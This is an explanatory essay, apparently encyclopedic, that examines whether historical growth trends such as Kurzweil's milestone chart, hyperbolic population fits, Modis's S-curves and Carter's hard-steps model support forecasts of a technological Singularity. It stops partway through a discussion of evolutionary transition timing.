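# Do historical trends point to a Singularity?

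## The Singularity and two views of history

The Singularity is the supposed event in which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes far faster than ever before. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which some quantity grows without limit or the usual equations stop working. Writers on technology borrowed it in the second half of the twentieth century, and some came to believe that history already shows the event approaching. They point to population, economic output, computing power and even biological evolution, all of which seem to speed up towards the present. People have long disagreed about whether such trends are evidence for superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, partly because they have meant different things by "Singularity".

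### What people have meant by it

Most histories of the idea begin with a second-hand remark. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the mathematician, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam set this beside von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science, and did not mention thinking machines in connection with it.

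In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". This argument doesn't depend on any historical trend, so even someone who thought that technology had advanced at the same slow pace since the Stone Age could accept it.

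Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined the two ideas. The earliest citation for *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction is a piece he wrote for the magazine *Omni* in 1983, which compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole. Ten years later, Vinge (1993) set out the idea at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He expected technology to create minds better than ours through computers, networks, close links between people and machines, or improvements to human biology. At that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge thought that von Neumann had meant ordinary progress, whereas he himself saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he thought, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

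After that, the term took on more meanings. Sandberg (2009) counted nine in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. In one of them, the Singularity is the moment when progress stops accelerating and begins to slow down, which is close to the opposite of what most people mean. People still use the term loosely. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), a sceptic, quotes Elon Musk saying in February 2025 that humanity was "on the event horizon of the singularity" and Sam Altman saying four months later that it was past the event horizon. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) remark in *From AGI to ASI* that people now use the term for any rapid take-off of AI, whether or not the mathematics contains a singularity.

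In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished three claims about the Singularity. The first is that change accelerates because technology feeds on itself, so things change faster now than 500 years ago, and changed faster then than 5,000 years ago. The second is that the future becomes unpredictable once minds smarter than ours are shaping it. The third is Good's claim that machines improve themselves. The three support one another in modest versions, but their strong versions conflict. For example, some people extend Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, in a smooth line to 2099. They are forecasting a world run by superhuman minds, which is impossible if the strong claim of unpredictability is true. They are also assuming that those minds will do nothing to speed up chip design, which contradicts the claim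 of self-improvement.

Of these claims, historical trends provide direct evidence only about acceleration. On self-improving machines, they offer at best analogies from older feedback loops (processes whose output increases their own inputs). They have almost no bearing on unpredictability, a claim Vinge himself came to hold less firmly. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson objected that anyone with a human level of cognition could understand higher minds at least in a general way. Vinge kept the contrary intuition but granted that a "more level-headed view" had come to look more and more plausible. The historical argument for a Singularity therefore has to show both that the acceleration is real and that it leads to superhuman AI. People who accept the acceleration often assume the second point without noticing.

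### One acceleration, or a trick of perspective

The inventor Ray Kurzweil takes that step openly. His "law of accelerating returns", as Sandberg sets it out, begins with evolution in general. Each stage produces more capable methods, which the next stage uses to go faster. Biology is one such process. It produced a species that makes technology, and technology continues the same process by other means. Any particular method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually exhausts its potential, but a new method then takes over and growth continues. Success also attracts resources, so the rate of growth itself rises. On this view, superhuman AI is the next stage of a process much older than humanity, and the best-known evidence offered for it is Kurzweil's chart of milestones since the Big Bang. The argument depends on biology and technology being the same process. Unless cells, brains and computers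 share some common measure, their histories are separate, and we can infer little about the speed of one from the speed of another.

Alexander Chislenko made the sharpest early objection in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, a debate Hanson organised in 1998. He argued that we pay most attention to the quantities "that are just about to peak", since those are the hottest trends of the day. People first focused, he said, on the population explosion, which for a while followed a hyperbolic "law". When population growth slowed, they plotted energy consumption, and when that slowed too, they turned to expansion into space and then to computer memory and speed. Each time, they saw all of history as a preparation for the explosion of that one quantity and forgot their recent excitement about another. Chislenko recalled calculating with his son when the boy would be as tall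 as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

This objection concerns selection. It does not show that any particular trend is false, but it explains why every generation would find a trend that seemed to lead up to its own time, even if no such trend existed. Vinge conceded the general point but denied that it covers computing. He argued that the plausible connection between powerful computation and superhuman intelligence gives an "external, objective excuse" for watching hardware in particular. This is a good reply if more computing does produce more intelligence. Vinge was not certain that it does, and sketched a world in which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that each tenfold improvement in hardware adds the same small step. Evidence since then favours the connection. Genewein and colleagues describe scaling laws, which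 relate an AI system's performance to the computing power behind it, as highly predictive over a limited range. But Vinge's reply uses this connection to defend only a trend of some decades, and does not defend trends drawn through the other thirteen billion years.

Kevin Kelly, whom Hanson had also invited to comment but who did not, later made a more geometrical objection. In his 2006 essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, Kelly argued that an exponential curve looks about to take off from every point along it. A curve drawn up to today shoots upwards at the right-hand edge. When the curve is extended by ten years, the part that looked vertical becomes part of the flat section, and a new vertical part appears. Benjamin Franklin, drawing the chart in 1800, would have concluded that the Singularity was happening then. Kelly accepted that great transitions occur,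 giving language and writing as examples, but thought that people recognise them only afterwards.

A third view holds that the last few centuries are already an abnormal period of transition, with unprecedented growth that cannot continue indefinitely. On this view, some new state of affairs is coming even if history has no destiny and no single acceleration runs through the past. Superhuman AI is one candidate.

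### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

How much Kelly's argument destroys depends on what kind of growth is going on. Suppose that a quantity y grows at a constant percentage rate s. The amount that it gains per unit of time, written dy/dt, is then

dy/dt = sy

This is exponential growth. At 2 per cent a year, y doubles about every 35 years, whatever its size. If an observer charts the last two centuries of such a curve and sets the present value at 100, the value a century ago is about 14 and the value two centuries ago is about 2. Observers in 1800 and 2200 would draw exactly the same chart. No date on the curve is special, and Kelly is right that a date only seems special because of when the observer is looking.

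Hyperbolic growth follows a different law:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), with B above 0

Dividing both sides by y gives a growth rate of s·y^B, which rises with y when B is positive. The exponent B, called the scale effect, determines how strongly the growth rate depends on y. A feedback loop can produce a positive B, as when more people have more ideas and those ideas make it possible to feed more people. When B = 0, growth is exponential. When B is above 0, y reaches infinity in a finite time, equal to 1/(s·B·y₀^B) for a starting value y₀. The date when this happens is called the blow-up date.

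If B = 1, s = 0.01, y starts at 0.5 and time is measured in years, the formula gives a blow-up date 200 years ahead. y doubles on the following schedule.

| Years left before the blow-up date | Value of y | Growth rate per year | Time taken by the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 100 years |
| 50 | 2 | 2% | 50 years |
| 25 | 4 | 4% | 25 years |
| 12.5 | 8 | 8% | 12.5 years |

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many more fit into the last 12.5 years (6.25 + 3.125 + 1.5625 + … = 12.5). With a smaller B, growth accelerates more slowly. At B = 0.1, each doubling takes about 93 per cent as long as the one before, which is very hard to distinguish from no acceleration in a patchy historical record.

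Observers at different points on a hyperbolic curve measure different growth rates. Someone living 100 years before the blow-up date measures growth of 1 per cent and someone living 50 years later measures 2 per cent, but if both fit the right curve, they arrive at the same calendar date. Kelly's objection therefore refutes any argument based on how steep a chart looks, but not one based on growth rates that have measurably risen over centuries. The objection can be tested by refitting the curve to newer data. If the blow-up date moves later with each refit, it is what Kelly calls a travelling mirage, but Kelly's explanation does not cover a date that stays the same.

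The blow-up date is a deadline for the model's failure, not a date when anything becomes infinite, and people who work with such models mostly read it that way. One day before that date, the quantity in the table would have to double within twelve hours, which a human population could not do because children take years to grow up. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows more generally that growth cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the time needed to go once round the feedback loop shrinks towards zero. If the loop has a shortest possible time, the model must fail before its blow-up date. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted curves of this family to population and to economic and financial indices and got a common date of 2052, give or take ten years. They took it to signal an abrupt change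 of regime, and suspected that the change had already begun because the growth rate of world population had peaked in 1970.

We cannot infer from the curve what will replace it. Genewein and colleagues expect that in finite systems frictions will usually bend it into an S-shape well before the date. This is less reassuring than it sounds because, as Ord points out, a hyperbola may stop fitting after a short time and still have held over many orders of magnitude, since so much of its rise comes at the end.

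### Four questions for any claimed trend

Given these laws, one question to ask about a trend offered as evidence for the Singularity is whether anyone measured the quantity independently of the theory. A count of people or of calculations per second does not depend on a belief in acceleration, but a list of the most important events in history depends on the judgement of its compiler, who lives at the recent end of the list and may overrate recent events.

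Some curve will fit nearly any rising trend, so the test is whether a hyperbolic curve fits better than the alternatives. These include a plain exponential, a series of separate jumps, growth that is superexponential (its percentage rate rises) but has no blow-up date, and the logistic curve, which Sandberg describes as exponential at first and then saturating. Telling them apart can take a lot of data. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied a version of the hyperbolic law in which improvements arrive one at a time, at random. They calculated how many improvements an observer must see to distinguish a steady rate of arrival from one that rises slightly with each improvement. At an error rate of 5 per cent, their formula gives about 70 if each improvement raises the rate by 1 per cent, and about 320 if each raises it by 0.1 per cent. These figures assume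 that the observer misses nothing, dates everything exactly, and knows beforehand both the starting rate and the size of the rise to look for, conditions that no historian of technology has had.

Fitting a curve to past data is easy, because s, B and the blow-up date can all be adjusted until the curve matches the points. An out-of-sample test, which checks the curve against data not used to fit it, is much harder to pass by accident. It would also expose a blow-up date that keeps receding as new data arrive.

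Finally, anyone citing a trend has to show that the quantity bears on machine intelligence, a requirement that follows from Chislenko's objection. Even if world population followed a perfect hyperbola for ten thousand years, with clean measurements and successful predictions, a reader could fairly ask what it had to do with computers. An answer has to name a mechanism, as Vinge did for hardware.

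## Lists of milestones from the Big Bang to the present

The most ambitious evidence for a Singularity is "Countdown to Singularity", a chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. It plots turning points in natural and human history, starting billions of years before humans existed, and they fall close to a straight line.

### Kurzweil's chart and his law

Each point on the chart is a milestone. Its horizontal position gives the time since the event, and its height gives the time from that event to the next. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances multiply the time by the same factor, and the chart can show both a decade and a billion years. Kurzweil drew several versions, and the best documented one uses dates from Theodore Modis, a physicist and professional forecaster. Korotayev (2018) reprints those dates in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*,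 and three of them are enough to explain the line.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years until the next milestone | Wait as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| First multicellular life | 1,000,000,000 | 570,000,000 | 57% |
| Invention of agriculture | 11,000 | 6,100 | 55% |
| Industrial revolution | 225 | 125 | 56% |

Other milestones are less regular. Across the whole list, the wait for the next milestone ranges from about a third of an event's age to nine tenths of it, but is typically about half, whether the event happened a billion years ago or a hundred. Because the wait shrinks in proportion to the age, the points form a diagonal running down towards the present.

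Kurzweil explains the line with his law of accelerating returns, under which each method levels off in an S-curve but a new one then takes over. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) notes that he applies the law to everything since the first chemical structures after the Big Bang, and extends it to a distant future in which intelligence spreads from Earth to fill the universe. Kurzweil writes of the "purpose" of technological change and calls the Singularity our "destiny".

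Such language recalls Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit who held that evolution was heading for a final union of minds, the Omega point. Fisher and Severini, of Georgetown University's department of government, cite the essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn, who found strong parallels between Teilhard's ideas and the Singularity movement, and possibly a direct historical link. Resembling theology doesn't make a trend false. But a list of past events can't show that they were destined, because it can't show that things could not have turned out otherwise.

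A simpler problem is that the chart cannot provide a date for the Singularity. Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005) noted that the line ran straight down to the present, which would make the Singularity imminent rather than forty years away. Kurzweil replied by email that it isn't valid to extend a plot with two logarithmic axes. He was right, since an axis of years before the present cannot show future dates. His own date of about 2045 came from forecasts of computer hardware.

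### A hyperbola with a date

Korotayev, who works in big history (the study of the cosmos, life and humanity as a single story), got a date out of the chart by turning it upside down. He divided one by each wait, which gives a rate of milestones per year, and looked for the curve that best fitted the rates. With t as the calendar year, he found

y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

This is hyperbolic growth with a blow-up date of 2029. The 2 in the numerator is equivalent to the table's rule of thumb, because if the wait is half the age, the rate is two divided by the age. Korotayev was surprised that Kurzweil had never noticed the hyperbola and had kept calling the pattern exponential.

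Kurzweil has said that the rate of progress doubles about every decade, which would be exponential growth and would never become infinite. At other times he has said that the doubling time itself shrinks. In *Appendix L*, an addition to one of his books, the historian Michael Bess takes this second description literally. The rate doubles after 14 years, then after seven, then after three and a half, and the fifteenth doubling takes about seven hours. Bess considers this absurd, and as a forecast it is. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 28 years, so a process that started in 2000 would end in 2028.

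Korotayev's strongest evidence is a second list. Alexander Panov, a Russian physicist, had compiled a series of "biospheric revolutions" without knowing of Modis's work. It runs from the origin of life four billion years ago through the Cambrian explosion, the first stone tools and the first printed books to the information revolution of 1950 and the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Panov calculated that each phase was shorter than the one before by a factor of about 2.67, and that the phases would run out in 2004. When Korotayev fitted his own equation to Panov's dates, he got

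y = 1.886 / (2027 − t)

The fits look almost perfect, with an R² (the share of the variation that a curve accounts for) of 0.9989 for Modis's list and 0.9991 for Panov's. However, such high values are easy to get here. Every milestone on a list happened before the list was compiled, so the wait from one milestone to the next can never exceed the first one's age, and half of the chart must be empty. On logarithmic scales that span nine powers of ten, waits scattered anywhere between a third and nine tenths of the age will look like a line.

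The date is much less certain than the fit. Applied to the same list, Panov's method and Korotayev's gave dates 23 years apart. The date depends almost entirely on the last few entries, because for an event two billion years old it makes no difference whether the blow-up comes in 2004 or 2104. Panov's last gap, from 1950 to 1991, is 41 years. Multiplying 41 by 1.886 and adding the result to 1950 gives 2027. If Panov had ended the list with the smartphone in 2007 instead of the fall of communism in 1991, the same calculation would give about 2057.

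Korotayev does not expect a Singularity on that date. He points out that world population followed a similar hyperbola until the early 1970s and then left it, well before the date when that curve would have become infinite. He thinks the pace of milestones has likewise already begun to slow, and he interprets the late 2020s as roughly the point where acceleration gives way to deceleration. Panov drew a similar lesson from his result and went on to study the slowdown of science and technology.

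A hyperbola is more believable if there is a mechanism behind it, and Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling singularities in macroevolution*, propose one. They suppose that new things arise from combinations of old ones. If M things exist, the number of possible combinations is 2^M − 1, which roughly doubles whenever one more thing appears. Large combinations are harder to achieve, so the authors let the chance of success fall with size, but the rate of novelty still grows exponentially with M:

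dM/dt = ν·e^(βM)

Here ν sets the time scale and β depends on how often combinations succeed. Writing ρ for the rate dM/dt and differentiating once more gives

dρ/dt = βρ²

which is hyperbolic growth with a scale effect of 1, exactly what Korotayev fitted. Bellina and colleagues add two warnings. If novelties arrive in whole steps, as they do in reality, the model grows explosively but never reaches infinity at a finite date. And the resemblance to population is partly superficial, because in one case the total follows the hyperbola and in the other only the rate does.

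This account is plausible for technology, since engineers do combine old parts into new machines. But M in these fits is the number of entries on Modis's or Panov's list, and Modis's entries include an asteroid collision. It is hard to see how a collision could combine with other milestones to produce the first apes.

### An S-curve through the same milestones

Modis never accepted the use that Kurzweil made of his data. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, collected 302 dates from thirteen sources, among them Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and a list from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer. He merged them into 28 "canonical" milestones and set out to measure how much complexity each had added to the world. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the wait until the next milestone, and then assumed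 that all 28 were equally important. It follows that

complexity added = constant / wait

So what Modis calls complexity is only the reciprocal of the gap between one milestone and the next. Oddly, this means that his figure for the Internet's complexity rose when he later decided that AI had arrived ten years ahead of schedule, because the gap after the Internet became shorter.

Modis fitted two curves to these numbers, using each milestone's place in the list instead of its date. In the first, which he calls exponential, each wait is about 47 per cent as long as the one before. This curve is exponential only per milestone. In calendar time it has a blow-up date, because the waits shrink by a constant factor. In the second, accumulated complexity follows an S-curve, so milestones come fastest around 1990 and then spread out again. Modis preferred the S-curve, which had a confidence level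 of 70 per cent, against 30 per cent for the exponential. These percentages are the probability that chance alone would produce a misfit at least as large if the curve were true, so 30 per cent is too high to reject the exponential. The two curves differ noticeably only at the last data point. David LePoire likewise observes in *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* that the data could be the first half of an S-curve or the approach to a singularity.

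The forecasts, however, are very different, and Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, set them side by side.

| Milestone after the Internet (1995) | Exponential curve | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

In that paper Modis reported that none of the five milestones predicted by the exponential curve had appeared. A year later, in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) said that one of them had, namely AI, which he dates to 2023. The exponential curve had predicted a milestone about 14 years after the Internet, and the S-curve had predicted one after 38 years. By Modis's dates, AI came after 28 years. He then refitted the S-curve to a shorter list of 14 human milestones, which put the next one at 2050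 to 2052. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, keeps that forecast. He expects a cluster of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing that will add less complexity than AI did.

This out-of-sample test is decisive evidence against the exponential curve but only weak evidence for the S-curve. In 2002 Modis calculated that the exponential curve would produce turning points as important as the Internet every five days by about 2025, which has not happened by anyone's count. How well the S-curve is doing depends on what counts as a milestone, and Modis, who made the forecast, also decides which events count. He recalls that a woman told him years ago he should have included Facebook, and that he did not take the idea seriously. His 2026 table has a single entry for "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media".

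Modis also has a theoretical reason to expect a decline. When cream mixes into coffee, the pattern starts simple, becomes complicated and ends simple, and he thinks that society's complexity must rise and fall in the same way. But the analogy is with a closed system, and the Earth receives energy from the Sun. Even if complexity eventually peaks, the analogy doesn't show that it is peaking now. Modis has relied on S-curves before and been wrong. Fisher and Severini recall that in 2005 he expected Internet use to level off at around 72 per cent of the population, whereas in the United States it has passed 90 per cent.

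### How memory can produce the line

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber listed major developments by counting back from 2040 in human lifetimes of 80 years. He found modern humans leaving Africa at 512 lifetimes, the bow and arrow at 256, agriculture at 128, and so on down to the personal computer at half a lifetime, all within about 10 per cent of the right date. He also explained why readers should be sceptical of his list, noting that he was born in 1963 and would very much like to see the end of the series.

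Schmidhuber suggested that a historian in 1525 could also have seen milestones converging on a nearby date. Printing reached Europe around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, the dates would converge on 1540. He explains this pattern by suggesting that people and societies may give equal amounts of memory to intervals that double in length as they recede into the past. Events between two and four lifetimes ago get about as much space as those between four and eight, so the chance of remembering an event is roughly inversely proportional to its age.

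To see how much this rule can explain, suppose that history does not accelerate and that exactly one important event happens every year. A compiler lists each event with a probability of 1.44 divided by its age in years. Between 10 and 20 years ago there were ten events, each with about one chance in ten of making the list, so about one does. Between 1,000 and 2,000 years ago there were a thousand events, each with about one chance in a thousand, so about one of those does too. The compiler therefore lists about one event for each doubling of age. Here is such a list as three different people would write it, with the most recent entry ten years old.

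| Year of writing | Events on the list | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 860, 1180, 1340, 1420, 1460, 1480, 1490 | 1500 |
| 1750 | 1110, 1430, 1590, 1670, 1710, 1730, 1740 | 1750 |
| 2000 | 1360, 1680, 1840, 1920, 1960, 1980, 1990 | 2000 |

Each gap is half as long as the one before, so the remaining gaps add up to the ten years left. In Korotayev's notation, each of these lists gives y = 2/(T − t), where T is the year of writing. For the real lists, he found numerators of 2.054 and 1.886.

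The match is incomplete because Korotayev's blow-up dates fall more than a quarter of a century after the real lists were compiled, around 2000. Perhaps compilers are cautious about including the newest events, which would lengthen the last gaps and make the blow-up date later. But the memory rule produces the line, the hyperbola and very nearly the constant without any acceleration in history, so the milestone lists cannot be evidence for acceleration unless someone can rule out the memory rule.

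Modis raised this problem himself in a 2012 book chapter, where he wondered whether there might be no acceleration at all and wrote that forgetting alone would be enough to explain the pattern. In his 2025 paper, he replies that the very greatest events survive the passage of time, and that his S-curve depends mostly on milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for people to have forgotten any of the most important events. But five centuries is long enough for forgetting to produce the pattern. In Schmidhuber's example of the historian, 80 years was enough, and people today would struggle to agree on the most important event of the 1610s.

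The way Modis processed the dates may well have strengthened the pattern. In 2002, he sorted the 302 dates into time bins to find the canonical milestones. The bins grew wider in proportion to their distance from the present, and he chose their widths so that each bin held one cluster. Plotting one milestone per bin gives a straight line on Kurzweil's chart almost regardless of what the bins contain.

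### Do the lists confirm one another?

Defenders answer that lists from different people agree. Korotayev says he began with serious doubts about these calculations, but the match between Modis and Panov changed his mind. The two men shared no sources. Modis used only Western works in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 references were by Russian scientists writing in Russian. They also chose mostly different events. Korotayev finds only one milestone, the origin of life, with the same name and date on both lists, and he can hardly match the lists at all for most of the time between the Cambrian explosion and modern humans.

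Korotayev takes the lists' disagreement over events as proof that they are independent, and neither compiler did copy the other. But both were looking back from about the year 2000, and if people remember fewer events from the more distant past in a regular way, that would shape both lists. The disagreement also weakens the case that the spacing reflects history itself. If history really moved in a few great jumps, two careful compilers should have found the same ones. They found different jumps with the same spacing, as we would expect if the spacing came from the way people choose events. The spacing could also match because both men were sampling from a past in which important events of every kind became steadily more common. The two lists can't settle which explanation is right, and more lists compiled around the same time would not help.

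Modis's thirteen sources are even less independent than that. Of the other twelve lists, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, and its calendar format distorted the dates, so Modis added a list of his own. He therefore largely chose the most recent milestones himself, and the forecasts depend mainly on those. For the 2025 version, he wrote to more than a hundred Nobel laureates. The few scientists who contributed to the new list saw the existing one first and suggested an addition or two. Another 25 milestones came from ChatGPT, which was trained on the same history books that people use.

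A better test would use old lists. If chronicles from 1750 or 1900 gave a blow-up date in the twenty-first century, that would be strong evidence of real acceleration. If they gave their own dates instead, memory would explain the apparent acceleration. Neither Modis nor Korotayev tried this. The closest thing is a 1909 forecast by the American historian Henry Adams that the line of progress would go to infinity by 2025 or earlier. Adams's date was not simply his own time, which counts slightly against the memory explanation, but he extrapolated from the growth of coal production, not from a list of great events.

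The lists also don't support an acceleration since the Big Bang, whatever they show about more recent times. Korotayev and LePoire, in *The Singularity in Big History*, distinguish the formation of galaxies, stars and planets, which slowed after the Big Bang, from the development of life and society, which sped up. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, traces the cosmic slowdown over several billion years. The slowdown doesn't appear in Modis's list because it treats "Big Bang and associated processes" as a single milestone, and the version that Kurzweil used starts later, with the Milky Way. Even in the history of life, some of the long early waits between milestones may reflect hard steps in evolution that had little to do with any law of acceleration.

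### Measuring energy instead of counting events

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson avoids the trouble with memory by using a physical measure. In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, Chaisson (2012) compares systems by their energy rate density, the energy that flows through each unit of mass in a given time. The Sun produces an enormous amount of energy, but it is so heavy that very little flows through each kilogram. These are some of his approximate values, converted to watts per kilogram.

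| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.00001 |
| Sun | 0.0002 |
| Most advanced plants | 1 |
| Human body | 2 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Laptop | 28 |
| Human society today | 50 |
| Boeing 747 | 2,700 |

Chaisson plotted the power per unit mass of each kind of system against the time it first appeared and got a curve that rises ever more steeply. Societies follow the same pattern, rising from about 3 watts per kilogram for hunter-gatherers to 10 for early farmers and 200 for the most developed countries today. These measurements don't depend on anyone's judgment of what is important, so they are better evidence of acceleration than any list of milestones. They do still involve some choices. For societies, Chaisson divides by the mass of the people alone, and including their roads and buildings would make the figure much lower.

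Chaisson concludes that a technological singularity "is indeed near", but he means less by this than Kurzweil does. He uses "singularity" for any major evolutionary milestone, such as the first stars, the origin of life or the birth of language, and he sees no reason to think the next one more fundamental than the others. He finds no purpose in the process, and considers his data too rough to tell whether machines will replace people, merge with them or live alongside them.

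The bigger problem is that energy rate density has little to do with intelligence, as Chaisson himself says. It ranks an airliner far above a brain. It doesn't even track the progress of computers. By Chaisson's figures, the room-sized ENIAC of the 1940s ran at about 6 watts per kilogram, the Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s at 32 and a recent laptop at 28. That is less than a fivefold rise in more than half a century, during which computers became millions of times faster. The growth of energy rate density is therefore far too slow to underlie Moore's law, though Chaisson suggests that it may.

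### From trend to inevitability

Fisher and Severini focus less on Kurzweil's data than on how his way of thinking has affected the debate about AI. They distinguish people who think that AI will probably transform society from those who think that it must, and argue that the second group's confidence comes from a view of history rather than technical knowledge. They argue that this view has persisted without the mystical language. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, distances himself from the Singularity movement in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, but still writes as if technology had a logic of its own that nobody could stop. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's arguments in *Superintelligence* (2014) and relied on surveys of experts. Fisher and Severini object that many of those experts had probably absorbed the same ideas, and note that the pollsters had recruited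 about 68 per cent of the respondents at conferences they ran themselves.

Modis's forecast is open to equally strong criticism. An S-curve makes sense for the share of people who use the Internet, because that share cannot exceed 100 per cent. The history of civilisation has no known ceiling, so a forecaster who fits an S-curve to it assumes the slowdown he claims to discover.

This criticism weakens the claim that superhuman AI is inevitable, but not the claim that it is likely, which people can defend using the performance of actual AI systems rather than milestones such as the Cambrian explosion. Fisher and Severini also note that belief in inevitability tends to be self-fulfilling. A company or government that thinks someone will inevitably build superhuman AI has a strong reason to try to be first, and if enough of them think this way, the technology will arrive sooner than it otherwise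 would have.

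## Whether evolution tends towards intelligence

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns describes biological evolution and technological progress as two stages of one process. This would be easier to believe if evolution reliably produced intelligent species, because the rise of humans would then be part of a trend. The obvious evidence for this is that life on Earth went from single cells to humans in about four billion years. But Earth is the only known case, and no one could have studied the question from a planet where intelligence had not evolved.

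### Why our own existence tells us so little

The evolution of intelligence on Earth doesn't show that intelligence is common, because observers see only histories that produced observers. Philosophers call this distortion observer selection. Suppose that intelligence evolves on half of all habitable planets in one universe and on one in a billion in another, and that both universes have enough planets for it to evolve somewhere. In both, everyone who wonders how common intelligence is lives on a planet where it evolved, and can trace their ancestors back to microbes. Observer selection doesn't show that intelligence is rare, either.

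Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, objects that this argument mishandles old evidence. He argues that Earth was an ordinary planet of its type before life began, so the fact that life then arose on it should count as some evidence. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) points out that even if Whitmire is right, one planet is only one data point.

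The date life began may offer a little more evidence. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025) gives odds of 3.8 to 1 in favour of a rapid start, rising to 8.7 to 1 if chemical traces from 4.1 billion years ago came from living things. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, find that the early start doesn't rule out life being rare. The cosmologist Paul Davies argues in Nautilus' *We Might Not Be So Strange* (2025) that nobody can estimate the odds of a process without understanding it. Even if life started easily, we still wouldn't know how hard it was to get from microbes to people.

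### Carter's hard steps

The timing of our arrival is better evidence of how readily intelligence evolves than the fact that we arrived. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that humans appeared when the Earth was nearly five billion years old, about half the Sun's expected lifetime of ten billion years. Stellar burning and biological evolution have little to do with each other, so there is no obvious reason for their timescales to be even roughly similar. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we would expect to find ourselves near a young Sun. If it usually took about as long, the match would be a coincidence. But if it usually takes far longer, most planets run out of time before it evolves, and on the few where it does evolve, it mostly does so late. Carter chose this last explanation and concluded that intelligent life is rare.

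In Carter's model, intelligence requires n hard steps in a fixed order. A step is hard if its average waiting time is much longer than T, the time the planet stays habitable. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter (2007) compares this to needing two sixes in a row with time for only a dozen throws of a die. On most planets, the steps don't all happen in time. Where they do, they are on average T/(n+1) apart, however hard each one was.

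To see why, suppose a step takes a trillion years on average. It is about equally likely to happen in any million years of a six-billion-year window, so if we know only that it happened in the window, every date is equally probable. The dates of n such steps are therefore like n points dropped at random on a line of length T and numbered from left to right. The points cut the line into n + 1 pieces with the same average length. If one step had been a thousand times harder, a thousandth as many planets would have succeeded, but the timing on those planets would be the same.

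The last of these pieces is the time between the arrival of intelligence and the end of the window, so we can estimate n from how much time is left. Carter originally assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned hydrogen, which suggested one or two hard steps. According to later climate models, the brightening Sun will make the Earth too hot in only about a billion years. T is then about six billion years, of which roughly five have passed.

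| Number of hard steps | Average spacing (billion years) | Average arrival of the last step (billion years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 5.3 |

The scatter around these averages is similar in size to the spacing between steps, so Carter accepts anything from about four to eight steps. He prefers six: the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, complex cells with nuclei (eukaryotes), sex, large animals and humans. If life began on Mars, only the last five happened on Earth.

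The steps in Carter's model happen by chance and at a steady average pace, so the model does not produce the acceleration that Kurzweil's law describes. On the milestone lists, each wait is about half as long as the one before.

### How unlikely the steps were

Carter assumed that the steps were hard and estimated their number. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues instead took up to four transitions as given (the origins of life, eukaryotes, sex and human intelligence) and used their dates to estimate how long each one takes on average. Their starting assumption, or prior, gave equal weight to every power of ten between a few minutes and ten billion billion years. They corrected for observer selection by dividing the probability of the observed dates by the probability that all the transitions would happen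 within the Earth's habitable lifetime.

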